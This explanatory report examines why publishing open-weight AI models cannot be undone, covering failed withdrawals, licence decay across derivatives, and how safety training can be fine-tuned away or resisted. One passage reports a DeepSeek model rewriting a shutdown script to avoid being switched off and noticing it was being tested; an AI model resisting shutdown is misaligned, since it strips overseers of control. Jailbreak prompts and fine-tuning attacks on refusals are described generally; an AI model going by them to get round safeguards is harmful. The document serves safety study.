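# Open-weight AI releases as irreversible decisions

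## What publishing model weights means and what control it gives up

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone can download. The weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how the model behaves. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI have published open-weight models. Researchers use them to study how models work, small firms build products on them, and hospitals and banks can run them without sending confidential data to an outside company.

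Publication also has the drawback that, unlike most decisions in the software business, it cannot be reversed. Once other people have copies of the weights, the developer cannot get them back. It is harder to say how complete that loss of control is and how heavily it should weigh in a decision to release.

### Weights, and degrees of openness

To run a language model, software converts the user's text into numbers, multiplies them by the model's weights, sums the results and repeats this through many layers to get a probability for each possible next piece of text. Training adjusts the weights over an enormous number of examples until the outputs come close to what the developer wants. The weights encode what the model has learned, according to a report that the White House ordered in 2023 from NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency.

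Weights are of no use without a few other components. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines an open-weight model as one that comes with its complete weights, its tokenizer (the program that cuts text into the units the model reads), a full description of its architecture, and enough code to run it on any input.

Published weights are a set of files. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, which take up 405 gigabytes at one byte per weight or 810 at two, so either version fits on a one-terabyte hard drive. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) puts the minimum hardware for running the model at eight high-end graphics processors, which cost at least $200,000, though a user can rent such machines from a cloud company. The paper therefore separates release, which makes a component available, from access, which depends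 on whether a given person can use it. Anyone can download an open-weight model, but some people can run only the small ones.

A closed model's weights stay on servers that the developer controls. Users reach the model through an app or through an API, which lets other programs send it requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a scale that starts with models no outsider can use, followed by access through apps, APIs and fine-tuning (further training that changes an existing model's behaviour) on the developer's machines. The scale continues with downloadable weights and ends with models published with their training data and code and no restrictions on use. The step from API to download matters most for control.

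Most downloadable models are not open source, although many people call them that. Their developers withhold the training code and data, and some, like Meta with Llama, attach licence terms stricter than open-source software normally carries. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) points out that an organisation with only the weights can continue training the model but cannot remake it with a different mixture of data or a different training objective. The missing training code and data hardly affect irreversibility, because anyone with the weights and the code to run them can use the model, alter it and pass it on.

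### What a host can do that a publisher cannot

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists seven powers that a developer has over a model it hosts: monitoring use, limiting the rate of requests, detecting unusual activity, revoking access, updating safeguards, investigating abuse and discontinuing the model. The developer loses all seven over any copy that someone downloads. These powers fall into four groups.

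| Power | While the developer hosts the model | Once someone else holds a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor use | Can screen inputs and outputs, keep logs and flag odd patterns | Sees nothing of private use |
| Ban users | Can check who a user is, cap requests and block accounts | Has no account to block |
| Repair faults | Can change the model or its filters for every user at once | Can publish a better version, which holders may ignore |
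| Withdraw the model | Can switch it off | Can delete its own download page and close its own service |

A developer that publishes a model's weights loses these powers only over the copies other people hold. If it also sells access to the model, it keeps every one of them over its own service. Kimi K3, a very large model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is an example. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot opened K3 to users on July 17, 2026, and stopped taking new subscriptions three days later because demand had outrun its computing capacity. The episode shows how easily a host can refuse new customers, though Moonshot's motive had nothing to do with safety. After Moonshot published the weights on July 27, it could still turn customers away from its own service, but they could go to another host or run K3 themselves.

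Hosting a model gives its developer only partial control. Users regularly find prompts that get around closed models' safeguards, and where a developer sells fine-tuning through an API, customers can train some of the safeguards away. A developer that publishes the weights gives up this partial control, including the ability to respond when it finds that a safeguard has failed.

### The irreversibility claim in three parts

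Bengio and colleagues write, "Once released, model weights cannot be recalled." More exactly, after publication the developer cannot ensure that people who have copies lose the capability, keep the model's safeguards in place or reveal what they use the model for. These three claims are not equally well supported.

First, the developer cannot recall the files. Hosting platforms such as Hugging Face and GitHub can remove a model, and Bengio and colleagues think this is a significant barrier to casual wrongdoers. But this removes only the platform's own copy, and people who saved the files can upload them elsewhere or share them privately. NTIA, slightly more cautiously, calls it "difficult" to "un-release" weights, which allows for an obscure model that few people ever downloaded. For a popular model, the claim that the files cannot be recalled is among the firmest in this field.

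The second part of the claim is that the developer cannot enforce safeguards. A filter that checks requests before they reach the model is a separate program, so anyone running a copy can leave it out. A trained habit of refusing dangerous requests is in the weights and travels with every copy, but further training can remove it, and so far determined attempts usually succeed. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which training on a small number of harmful examples undid a model's safety training, and warns that ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data can erode it too. This part of the claim describes current technology. Researchers are trying to build safeguards that withstand tampering, and if they succeeded, the second part would weaken but the first would be unaffected.

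Third, a developer cannot see how a model is used on somebody else's machine, so it cannot spot a pattern of abuse or trace a harmful output back to a user. Tse and colleagues suggest gathering indirect evidence by watching the altered versions that people post in public and inferring likely abuse from what hosts see on comparable closed models. Neither method detects a model running on a private server. That privacy is a large part of what makes open weights attractive to a hospital with patient records, and a developer cannot provide it to the hospital without also providing it to criminals.

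The third loss makes the other two worse, because a developer that cannot see how people use its model may never find out that it has something to recall or repair.

Publishing weights is irreversible whether or not the model is dangerous, and the permanence of a weak model's weights is no cause for concern. Permanence matters when a model turns out to be more capable than its developer thought, which can happen well after release. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) lists among the risks of open weights that later improvements can raise a model's abilities well above what pre-release tests showed.

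"Loss of control" here means that developers and governments can no longer withdraw, monitor or change a capability. In AI safety, the term usually refers to an AI system escaping the control of the people operating it. A published model can follow every instruction and still be outside its developer's control, because the developer no longer decides who gives the instructions. Tse and colleagues leave the escape scenario out of their list of risks because, they say, there is no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does. Some of them work for Z.ai, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models, so they have a stake in that conclusion, but it is sensible to treat the two problems separately anyway.

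Their framework also states that a developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time but can never withdraw them afterward. Some developers have switched to keeping newer models private, but the weights they had already published remain available. Keeping weights private preserves the option to publish later, though it is less secure than it sounds, because a thief or a careless partner could release them just as irreversibly.

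### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology studies, described a more general form of this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can steer a technology early on, but they know too little about its effects to say where it should go. By the time they know the effects, steering has become slow and expensive. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) applies Collingridge's words to AI: "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". His example was the car. In 1908 engineers and legislators could easily have altered its design and use, but nobody could have predicted smog or lead in petrol. Decades later everyone could see these harms, but whole economies had grown up around the car. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) explains that change becomes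 harder because technologies come to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many.

That process took half a century for the car. Releasing a model's weights can do much of it in a day, because the developer loses control once others copy the weights, even if nobody depends on the model yet. Before release, the developer can test for another month, admit only a few vetted users, or cancel. A day after release, it can't restrict or withdraw the copies already taken, and it knows little more about the model's effects. This is worse in one respect than Collingridge's own case, because the people who finally faced the car's harms at least knew what they were. A developer that has just published weights is as ignorant as the engineers of 1908 and has less power to change course than their successors had. NTIA saw the same difficulty for government: evidence that would justify restricting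 a model's weights may emerge only after they are released.

*Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) reviews the remedies Collingridge proposed for the dilemma, including keeping options open and preferring decisions that are easy to correct. He called a decision "corrigible" if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and then undo it at little expense. Publishing weights meets both conditions poorly, because hidden use delays the discovery of a mistake and the files are permanent, so the mistake can't be undone.

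The comparison with Collingridge's dilemma has two limits. First, publishing the weights abruptly ends the developer's control, but governments, cloud companies and chip suppliers keep some of theirs, particularly over models too large to run at home. Second, some technologies' effects are easier to predict than others'. Croy objects that Collingridge treated new technologies as complete mysteries, when anyone could forecast the effects of an electric car in 1990 far better than those of the car in 1908. By the same reasoning, a developer can partly predict the effects of publishing a model much like several already in circulation. The dilemma is most severe for a model that can do something no published model could do before.

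### A short timeline of releases

- **2019.** OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages, a smaller and weaker version first and the full one later. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) contrasts this with its predecessor, GPT-1, whose code and weights OpenAI had simply made public.
- **2023.** By early March the weights of LLaMA, a Meta model, had leaked online. Meta at first fought the spread of the copies, and on July 18 it published a successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download.
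- **January 2025.** The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that matched OpenAI's closed model o1 on a number of benchmarks.
- **August 2025.** OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. In July it had put the release off for more safety testing. OpenAI's Aidan Clark gave the reason in a line that appears in The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025): "This one can't be deprecated." To deprecate a piece of software is to retire it, which is what OpenAI can do with an old model on its own servers.
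- **July 2026.** Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion of them by the count on the company's own site, Kimi.
- **August 2026.** Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, the successor to its GLM-5.2, on August 14 and held the weights back. The company explained that the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned. It published the weights on August 28, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026).

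Kimi K3's weights became downloadable ten days after the model was first announced, and GLM-5.3's after fourteen days. For part of that time, Z.ai had vetted security partners examine GLM-5.3, while it could still have decided to withhold the weights.

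## How copies spread and what happened when developers tried to withdraw them

Developers usually publish a model by uploading its files to Hugging Face, which hosts more than two million models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b* page holds 196 gigabytes of files, which anyone with a one-gigabit connection can copy in under half an hour. Once a few people have copied them, OpenAI's page is only one of many places to get the model.

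### From one upload to thousands of versions

By March 2026, OpenAI's page for gpt-oss-120b showed 4.6 million downloads a month (OpenAI, 2025). This figure doesn't measure users, since a company's servers may download the same files every time they start. It also excludes copies that people get elsewhere. Red Hat AI's *gpt-oss-120b* page carries the same weights under a separate account. LM Studio, an app for running models on one's own computer, also offers the model in its catalogue and lists 2 million downloads of it (LM Studio, 2025).

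People can also share weights without any website. In a peer-to-peer system such as BitTorrent, everyone who downloads a file also sends pieces of it to others, so there is no central server to shut down. The file remains available as long as someone with a complete copy stays online.

Volunteers then shrink the files through quantisation, which stores each weight less precisely. Using four bits instead of sixteen, for instance, cuts the file to about a quarter of its size, with some loss of quality. People also make further copies from the compressed versions. One Hugging Face user offers a version of gpt-oss-120b converted from LM Studio's copy.

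Other people change what the model does by fine-tuning it, attaching an adapter (a small file of adjustments to the weights) or merging it with another model by combining the two sets of weights. The largest family of such derivatives comes from the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen models. By mid-August 2026 Hugging Face had counted 2,045 million downloads of Qwen models that year and 151,448 derivatives, according to TNW's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model*. Alibaba claims 3 billion downloads and more than 300,000 derivatives. Some of the difference may come from other platforms, including one run by Alibaba, whose downloads Hugging Face can't count. Even the lower download count is far above the 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta that Fortune (2026) cites from the same Hugging Face report. Users added 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of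 2026, according to Constellation Research, which also cites the report.

Anyone who re-uploads a model can rename it, and a search for the original name will then miss the copy. For example, the hosting company OctoAI offered Microsoft's WizardLM-2 as "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned", though it was not trying to hide the model.

Few models spread this far. Hugging Face (2026) found that about half the models on its site had fewer than 200 downloads in total, while the 200 most popular accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. A developer who deletes an unpopular model the day after release may well delete every copy, but nobody would report it. The withdrawals that journalists have covered all involve models that many people wanted, so they are good evidence about the releases that matter most but not about the rest.

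### Four attempted withdrawals

Meta had the best legal position of any developer that has tried to withdraw a model, because it had never allowed anyone to pass LLaMA on. On February 24, 2023, it offered the model to approved researchers under a noncommercial licence. A week later, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the whole package on the forum 4chan, and users soon put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* reports that someone also proposed adding the link to LLaMA's GitHub page.

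On March 20, about two and a half weeks after the leak, Meta sent GitHub a copyright notice against llama-dl, a project that helped people download the model. Meta (2023) argued that most of the project's forks (copies under other users' accounts) also infringed its rights. GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories, but this did not affect the torrents. Meanwhile, programmers got a mid-sized LLaMA running on a laptop, and Stanford researchers made a variant, Alpaca, that could run on a phone, according to Mondaq. In June, two US senators wrote to Meta about the model's "unrestrained availability" (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2023).

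Microsoft moved much faster with WizardLM-2, a language model that its researchers released in April 2024. It deleted the model a few hours later because the team had missed the company's required toxicity testing. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reported that several people had already downloaded the model and that they re-uploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face. OctoAI, an outside company, had just launched a hosted version when Microsoft withdrew the original. OctoAI then published its own toxicity test results for the model, too late to stop the release.

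Stanford researchers found links to images of child sexual abuse in a database used to train Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022, and one of them called for developers to withdraw the affected models. At the end of August 2024, the company Runway removed the model from its Hugging Face page. Runway called this a "planned deprecation" of code that nobody was actively maintaining, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. People had downloaded the model from Hugging Face over 6 million times in the month before. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) reports that it stayed available on another site, Civitai, along with hundreds of derivatives.

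Stable Diffusion v1.5 also returned to Hugging Face, where a community account had posted a mirror by September 7, little more than a week later. The mirror's page, *SD v1.5*, showed 3.77 million downloads a month in April 2025 and 2.36 million in November. An archived Hugging Face page, *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, links to a file it describes as "hash-identical" to Runway's. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, so a match means the two files are the same to the last bit.

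Downloads from the main page fell by more than a third in seven months. Runway's removal can't account for all of that drop, because the model was already old and users were moving to newer ones. Some users may also have switched to other mirrors, which the figure doesn't include. Even if the removal had caused the entire drop, more than half of the downloads would have continued.

The most recent of the four cases is VibeVoice, a Microsoft model that turns text into long spoken conversations. Microsoft published it on August 25, 2025. Ten days later it deleted the larger version from Hugging Face and took down the code, according to a backup that a user posted on PyPI (2025), a site for Python software. The next day, Microsoft (2025) explained that people had used the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent". The smaller model stayed on Microsoft's *VibeVoice-1.5B* page.

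Outsiders had saved both the code and the large model before Microsoft withdrew them. The *vibevoice-models* mirror on Hugging Face uses a copy of the large model that someone uploaded on September 4, and a group called vibevoice-community took over the code. The group has since added unofficial fine-tuning tools, so people can now do more with the software than when Microsoft supported it. Microsoft also had weaker legal grounds than Meta for removing copies, because it had released the model under the MIT licence, which lets anyone redistribute it. The user who posted the *VibeVoice 7B* copy on Hugging Face cites that licence and invites any rights holder who disagrees to file a complaint.

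OpenAI had a much easier time withdrawing a closed model. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares this with the release of gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI had no way to reverse. Nobody outside the company had a copy of the faulty GPT-4o to keep using or repost, so OpenAI could remove it for every user at once. OpenAI had no better foresight than Microsoft and learned the extent of the fault from outsiders after release, but it could still withdraw the faulty version.

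### What a withdrawal can achieve

A developer that withdraws a model might want to delete every copy, make the model harder to find, or end its own support and updates.

None of the four withdrawals came close to deleting every copy. WizardLM-2 is the clearest example, because Microsoft withdrew it within hours and it had already spread. Acting faster might not have helped, since some people save new models as soon as they appear. A withdrawal is likely to work only if the developer is lucky or few people notice the model, and a developer can't count on people overlooking a model good enough to be worth withdrawing.

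A model can be made harder to find, but usually not for long. GitHub's action against 403 repositories removed many convenient links at once. Developers whose software fetched Stable Diffusion from Runway's page had to find a new address. Such obstacles may stop a casual user, but a determined one can get past them by searching or asking on a forum.

Hosting sites run into the same difficulty when they remove models. In 2025 Civitai, under pressure from payment companies, banned models that imitate real people. Users moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in early October 2026 Hugging Face removed a derivative of GLM-5.3 marketed for cyberattacks but left similar models up. Strangers had made these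 derivatives, and the original developers had no power to remove them.

A developer can end support for a model without anyone else's cooperation, as Runway and Microsoft both did. This matters most for a model that needs regular repairs or relies on code that only the developer understands, and least for one with a large following that can maintain it. Deleting the model's page also reduces safety, because it removes the one place where most users would have looked for a warning or a corrected version. They go instead to mirrors, where strangers write the instructions.

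Withdrawing a popular model mostly slows new users down, but it can't undo the release. The delay can still be worthwhile, particularly if a better model is about to make the old one unattractive.

### How far licence terms travel

A licence may also give a developer some control over how its model is used. Some licences, including Meta's for Llama, forbid particular uses and are supposed to bind people who build on the model as well. Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0, which covers gpt-oss-120b, contain no such prohibitions. People who make or use derivatives can follow a licence's prohibitions only if they know about them.

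Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, measured how long that knowledge survives. They collected 2,142,823 public model pages from Hugging Face in October 2025 and used the tags and descriptions to identify 1,033,781 links between a parent model and a derivative. A program searched each model's licence for limits on use, such as bans on surveillance or malware. In a check against 200 hand-reviewed licences, 96% of those it flagged had such limits, and it caught 91% of the ones that did. The researchers selected 1,916 models with such limits and no known parent, and traced 133,812 descendants up to ten steps away.

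The share of descendants that still showed the restrictions halved every 1.31 steps, which works out to about 59% for direct derivatives, 35% for derivatives of those and 20% one step further on. Much of the loss comes from developers who state no recognisable licence. Merging is a smaller problem. When someone combined a restricted model with an unrestricted one, the result carried a permissive licence in 6.6% of cases, compared with 4.5% when all the parent models had restrictions.

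Xu and colleagues also estimated how often an outsider could tell from public records whether any limits apply. This was possible for 38% of direct derivatives, about half of the models two to four steps down, 26% after six steps and 9% after seven. They define the "governance horizon" as the first step at which the share drops to 20% or less, which puts it at seven. That number makes the records seem better than they are, because outsiders could not tell whether limits apply to most direct derivatives. With a threshold of 40%, the horizon would be one step.

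Ordinary software has better records of what it is built from than AI models do. A Python package lists the other packages it needs in machine-readable form, and each of those keeps its own licence. A derivative model absorbs its parent's weights, and its maker can leave the parent out of the description. Xu and colleagues scored Python licences from 0, for permissive terms, to 1, for terms that people must carry over to altered versions. Starting from packages at 1, the average fell to 0.42 within two steps, then levelled off between 0.30 and 0.42 instead of continuing towards 0. Python licences therefore also weaken quickly at first, and the comparison with models is loose because the scores track a different kind of restriction.

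The researchers simulated two changes to Hugging Face's rules. Automatically copying the parent's licence to each derivative made no difference to the horizon when the rule applied to fewer than half of the unlabelled models. Many family lines have no licence upstream to copy. Requiring every model to declare a licence, with a restrictive one as the default, worked better. At 75% enforcement, the average horizon was about 20 steps, although individual runs ranged from 8 to more than 30.

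Two other audits found similar losses when models are built into applications. Permissive licences usually ask people to keep the copyright notice, which is about the lightest condition a licence can set. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) traced 2,104 links from properly labelled models to applications and found the notice in only 121 of them. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) followed 87,639 chains from a dataset through a model to an application, all with known licences, and found that 37.5% lost at least one category of licence terms along the way.

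Xu and colleagues point out that a restriction may still be legally binding after it has disappeared from the public pages. Someone who builds on a seventh-generation derivative could be breaking the original developer's terms with no practical way to find out what those terms are.

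## Which safeguards survive publication

Licence terms restrain only people who read and choose to obey them. Developers also rely on technical safeguards, and what happens to these at publication depends mainly on where they are implemented. Monitoring, content filters and account bans are part of the service around a model, while refusals of dangerous requests are trained into the weights. Developers can also keep dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it.

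### Filters stay on the developer's servers

Developers do not normally release content filters with a model's weights, but they can. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, published filters are useful against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, and other companies can build them into their products.

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) gives an idea of how much protection a downloader misses. DeepSeek paid Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety in China, to examine a model released on August 13, 2026. DeepSeek had no say in the tests or the conclusions. According to Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), the assessment included 36 evaluations: 16 of the model's capabilities, 13 of its behavior and 7 of its resistance to attack.

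Prompts written to get around safeguards lowered the safety scores of DeepSeek's model by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. DeepSeek's service-side guardrails improved resistance to these attacks by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. In another test, the model could avoid being switched off by rewriting a shutdown script, and it did so in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them. Concordia AI urges caution about these figures because the model often showed signs of recognising that it was being tested. With guardrails on, DeepSeek's model was at least as safe as the comparable open-weight models in the study.

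Even the unguarded scores may overstate how safe the published model is. Concordia AI tested the model through an API, with its trained refusals still in place, so the scores apply to a downloader who does not change the weights.

DeepSeek published a new release policy on December 3, about a week after the assessment. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that approval to offer a model online no longer counts as approval to publish its weights. Before any open release, the company will switch off its external guardrails and test the model again. This test covers the model as a user would run it unmodified, but not after a user has trained it to stop refusing requests.

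### Refusals and the safety gap

Further training can remove refusals because safety training mostly changes what a model does with its knowledge and leaves the knowledge where it was.

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) measures how much danger a model's refusals conceal. It defines the safety gap as the difference in "effective dangerous capabilities" between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. It estimates those capabilities by multiplying the share of dangerous requests the model complies with by its accuracy on a multiple-choice test of related but harmless knowledge. A model that gets 85% of the test right and complies with 4% of the requests scores 0.03. If it complied with 95% of them, it would score 0.81.

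The researchers tested Llama-3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion weights and Qwen-2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion. The original Llama models typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, while the versions with their safeguards removed complied with up to 95%. Removing the safeguards hardly affected the models' knowledge. Accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest, with or without safeguards.

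Nearly all the Llama models scored below 0.05 on biology with safeguards in place, whatever their size, but their scores rose with model size once the safeguards were removed. The Qwen family showed the same pattern. A developer that tested only the versions with safeguards would therefore see no sign that its larger models were more dangerous to publish. Developers can instead test a version without refusals, as OpenAI did before releasing gpt-oss.

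The trend is more reliable than the individual scores. A model may get the harmless facts in the test right and still be unable to answer the dangerous question, so the measure can overstate the risk. Dombrowski and colleagues also studied only two model families, neither of which had safeguards designed to resist tampering.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Since 2023, researchers have tried to make safeguards in the weights harder to remove. In one common approach, the developer simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during training and adjusts the weights so that the model still behaves safely after it. Another approach, unlearning, tries to remove knowledge from a trained model, for example by pushing its internal response to dangerous text toward random noise.

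Early results looked good. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced a method called TAR and reported that attackers could not remove its safeguards even with hundreds of fine-tuning steps, each of which updates the weights once. The paper on another method, RepNoise, reported that a model treated with it still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after training on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

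Qi, Wei and colleagues then repeated the tests in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). The original RepNoise code fixed the order of the training examples, so every run of the attack was identical. When the researchers shuffled the examples and ran the attack five times, keeping the same model, code, data and settings, the defence could fail. TAR could fail after equally small changes, such as a different random seed or a slightly different format for the test questions. Both teams had shown that their defences withstood particular attacks, but an attacker can easily choose another. The failures don't necessarily mean that either team was dishonest.

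Qi and colleagues also found that models often retained "unlearned" information in an easily recoverable form. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) argues that this is because models aren't organised in a way that suits the precise removal of one body of knowledge.

Qi and colleagues recommend that developers make narrower claims about their safeguards, as the makers of safes do. A safe with a TL-15 rating can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating doesn't cover longer attacks. Someone who has downloaded a model has unlimited time to attack its safeguards, and the developer can't repair them on that copy.

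In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an attacker keeps training the model. They surveyed fifteen defences and found that each assumed a limited attacker, for example by simulating only a short attack. They then applied six of the defences to four models with 7 to 8 billion weights and continued the same harmful training for longer, at three learning rates. In all 72 runs, the model ended up more harmful than it was at release.

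That count would include even a tiny increase, but the average increase was 0.372 on a harmfulness score from 0 to 1. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, all six defended models finished within 0.013 of the undefended one. The one clear exception was a defence called VAA, which kept harmfulness low throughout on one of the four models. In some other runs, the attack also damaged the model's general abilities, which is a partial success for the defender because an attacker wants a model that is both harmful and competent.

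*TamperBench* (2026) tested 21 open-weight models against a wider range of attacks, nine in all, and similarly found current defences of this type "largely unsuccessful under systematic stress testing".

A newer method, PATCHER, does better. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes training a model against much longer simulated attacks than were practical with earlier methods. After one attack on a model with 1.5 billion weights, 18.2% of harmful requests succeeded, compared with 56.0% for a model with ordinary safety training. But when the attacker used a different set of harmful examples, PATCHER only lowered the rate to 71.4%, from 76.1% with ordinary safety training. TAR did worse than ordinary safety training in the same experiments, although that result deserves some scepticism because the test was run by the developers of a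 rival method. The researchers also tried PATCHER on models with 4 and 8 billion weights.

As of 2026, tamper-resistant training can make an attack slower and more expensive, and sometimes degrade the resulting model. No such method has held up across different models and attacks, and the experiments have used models far smaller than the ones that cause most concern.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data

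Filtering the training data has a better record. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough public test in *Deep Ignorance*. They removed text about dual-use biology, which is useful both in medicine and in making weapons, and trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch.

They drew a list of keywords from 24,453 documents on the subject. The stronger of their two filters discarded every document that contained at least two of these keywords, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. The weaker filter did the same in the main phase, but in the final phase it passed the flagged documents to a small classifier, which cleared nearly half of them. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

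The researchers measured the models' knowledge with harmless questions about subjects relevant to biological weapons. They had to remove many questions that a model could answer without knowing any biology. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, compared with 25% for random guessing.

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text on the missing subjects, more than ten times as much as defences added after training could withstand. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, one of those later defences, but had no effect on the filtered models.

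The filtering caused no visible loss of ordinary skills. The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on questions from 53 subjects outside biology and on tests of common sense and reading comprehension.

The attack's ten thousand steps took only about 17 hours on two high-end processors, so a well-funded group could run many more. It would also need a large collection of suitable text, which removing a refusal does not require.

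Filtering failed when the researchers supplied the information in the prompt. They wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers and gave the models each question with its summary. The filtered models answered well because they could still understand the text they were given. Adding circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous material, prevented this. But none of the models withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied text.

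O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right text could read it without the model's help. This is reassuring for a small model that only repeats the text, but less so for a highly capable one, which might explain and combine technical papers better than the person who found them.

The team also tried replacing the filtered-out biology with false biology. This did not convincingly improve on filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous subjects.

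Other attempts at filtering have had mixed results. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a model's training data. This cut the model's accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33%, measured relative to chance, and preserved its useful abilities. Casper and colleagues cite a study that found filtering ineffective for gpt-oss. They conclude that filtering can work when a developer removes an entire scientific field, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity or for narrow scientific topics. It is unclear whether filtering can work for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge of how software fails.

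Model size is the other large uncertainty. Kimi K3 is about 400 times as large as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta have all reported looking into filters for some harmful content, but the UK AI Security Institute notes that the details and effects are not public.

### Modules that a developer can withhold

Filtering also removes knowledge that legitimate researchers need. Anthropic calls it "a blunt instrument", because it produces one model with one fixed set of abilities. A vaccine laboratory that needs advanced virology knowledge would have to use a separate model, and training a second frontier model is extremely expensive.

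*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026), from the company AE Studio in collaboration with Anthropic, proposes a method called GRAM. It adds a small block of extra neurons to every layer of the model for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on a virology text, it uses both its general weights and the virology block to predict the words, but the training mainly updates the block. The developer can later delete the block, which removes most of the model's virology knowledge.

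The team first tried this on children's stories. Their model had 26 million weights and learned 48 story topics, four of which had their own modules. Deleting the module for a topic such as aliens left a model that performed almost exactly like one never trained on those stories.

A larger experiment used an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialist code. Deleting the modules worked nearly as well as filtering the training data and barely reduced the model's general performance. When the researchers fine-tuned the model to bring the deleted knowledge back, they mostly failed. They also tested an unlearning method for comparison, and there fine-tuning recovered almost all the knowledge the method was meant to remove.

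With GRAM, a single training run with four modules can produce sixteen versions of a model, depending on which modules the developer leaves in. A simpler alternative is to train a model on filtered data and then teach it the sensitive subjects through adapters. This did about as well in the main tests, but the adapters interfered with one another when several were active at once.

GRAM also works better than filtering when labels are imperfect. With the labels removed from half of the training data, GRAM separated the sensitive knowledge more cleanly. However, those labels were removed at random, and real labeling errors would probably follow a pattern. For example, a classifier might consistently miss dangerous material written in an unusual style or language.

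The experiments were designed for hosted models, where a company could switch on the virology module for a vetted laboratory. But a developer could also delete the modules before publishing the weights, a use AE Studio promotes in a press release. The release quotes a July 2026 statement in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cites the research as a promising way to make open-weight models safer. Both companies are praising their own work, but the idea follows directly from the experiments. The developer could publish the general model and keep the virology module on its own servers, so that it could still monitor the module's use and ban customers.

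The GRAM models ranged from 50 million to 5 billion weights. Anthropic has not used the method in its products, and the team has yet to work out how to turn such a model into an assistant that follows instructions. Across this range, both GRAM and filtering became more effective with size, leaving the stripped models further behind a model trained on everything. Roland and colleagues are right to find this trend encouraging, but the larger stripped models still knew more about virology than the smaller ones did, so the trend doesn't guarantee that a very large model would fall below any particular level of danger.

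### Encryption and hardware locks

A developer could instead encrypt the weights it distributes, so that only an approved processor can unlock and run them. The developer's server would send the key only after checking that the processor is genuine and is running approved software. Nvidia sells data-centre processors with such features, so model size is not the main obstacle.

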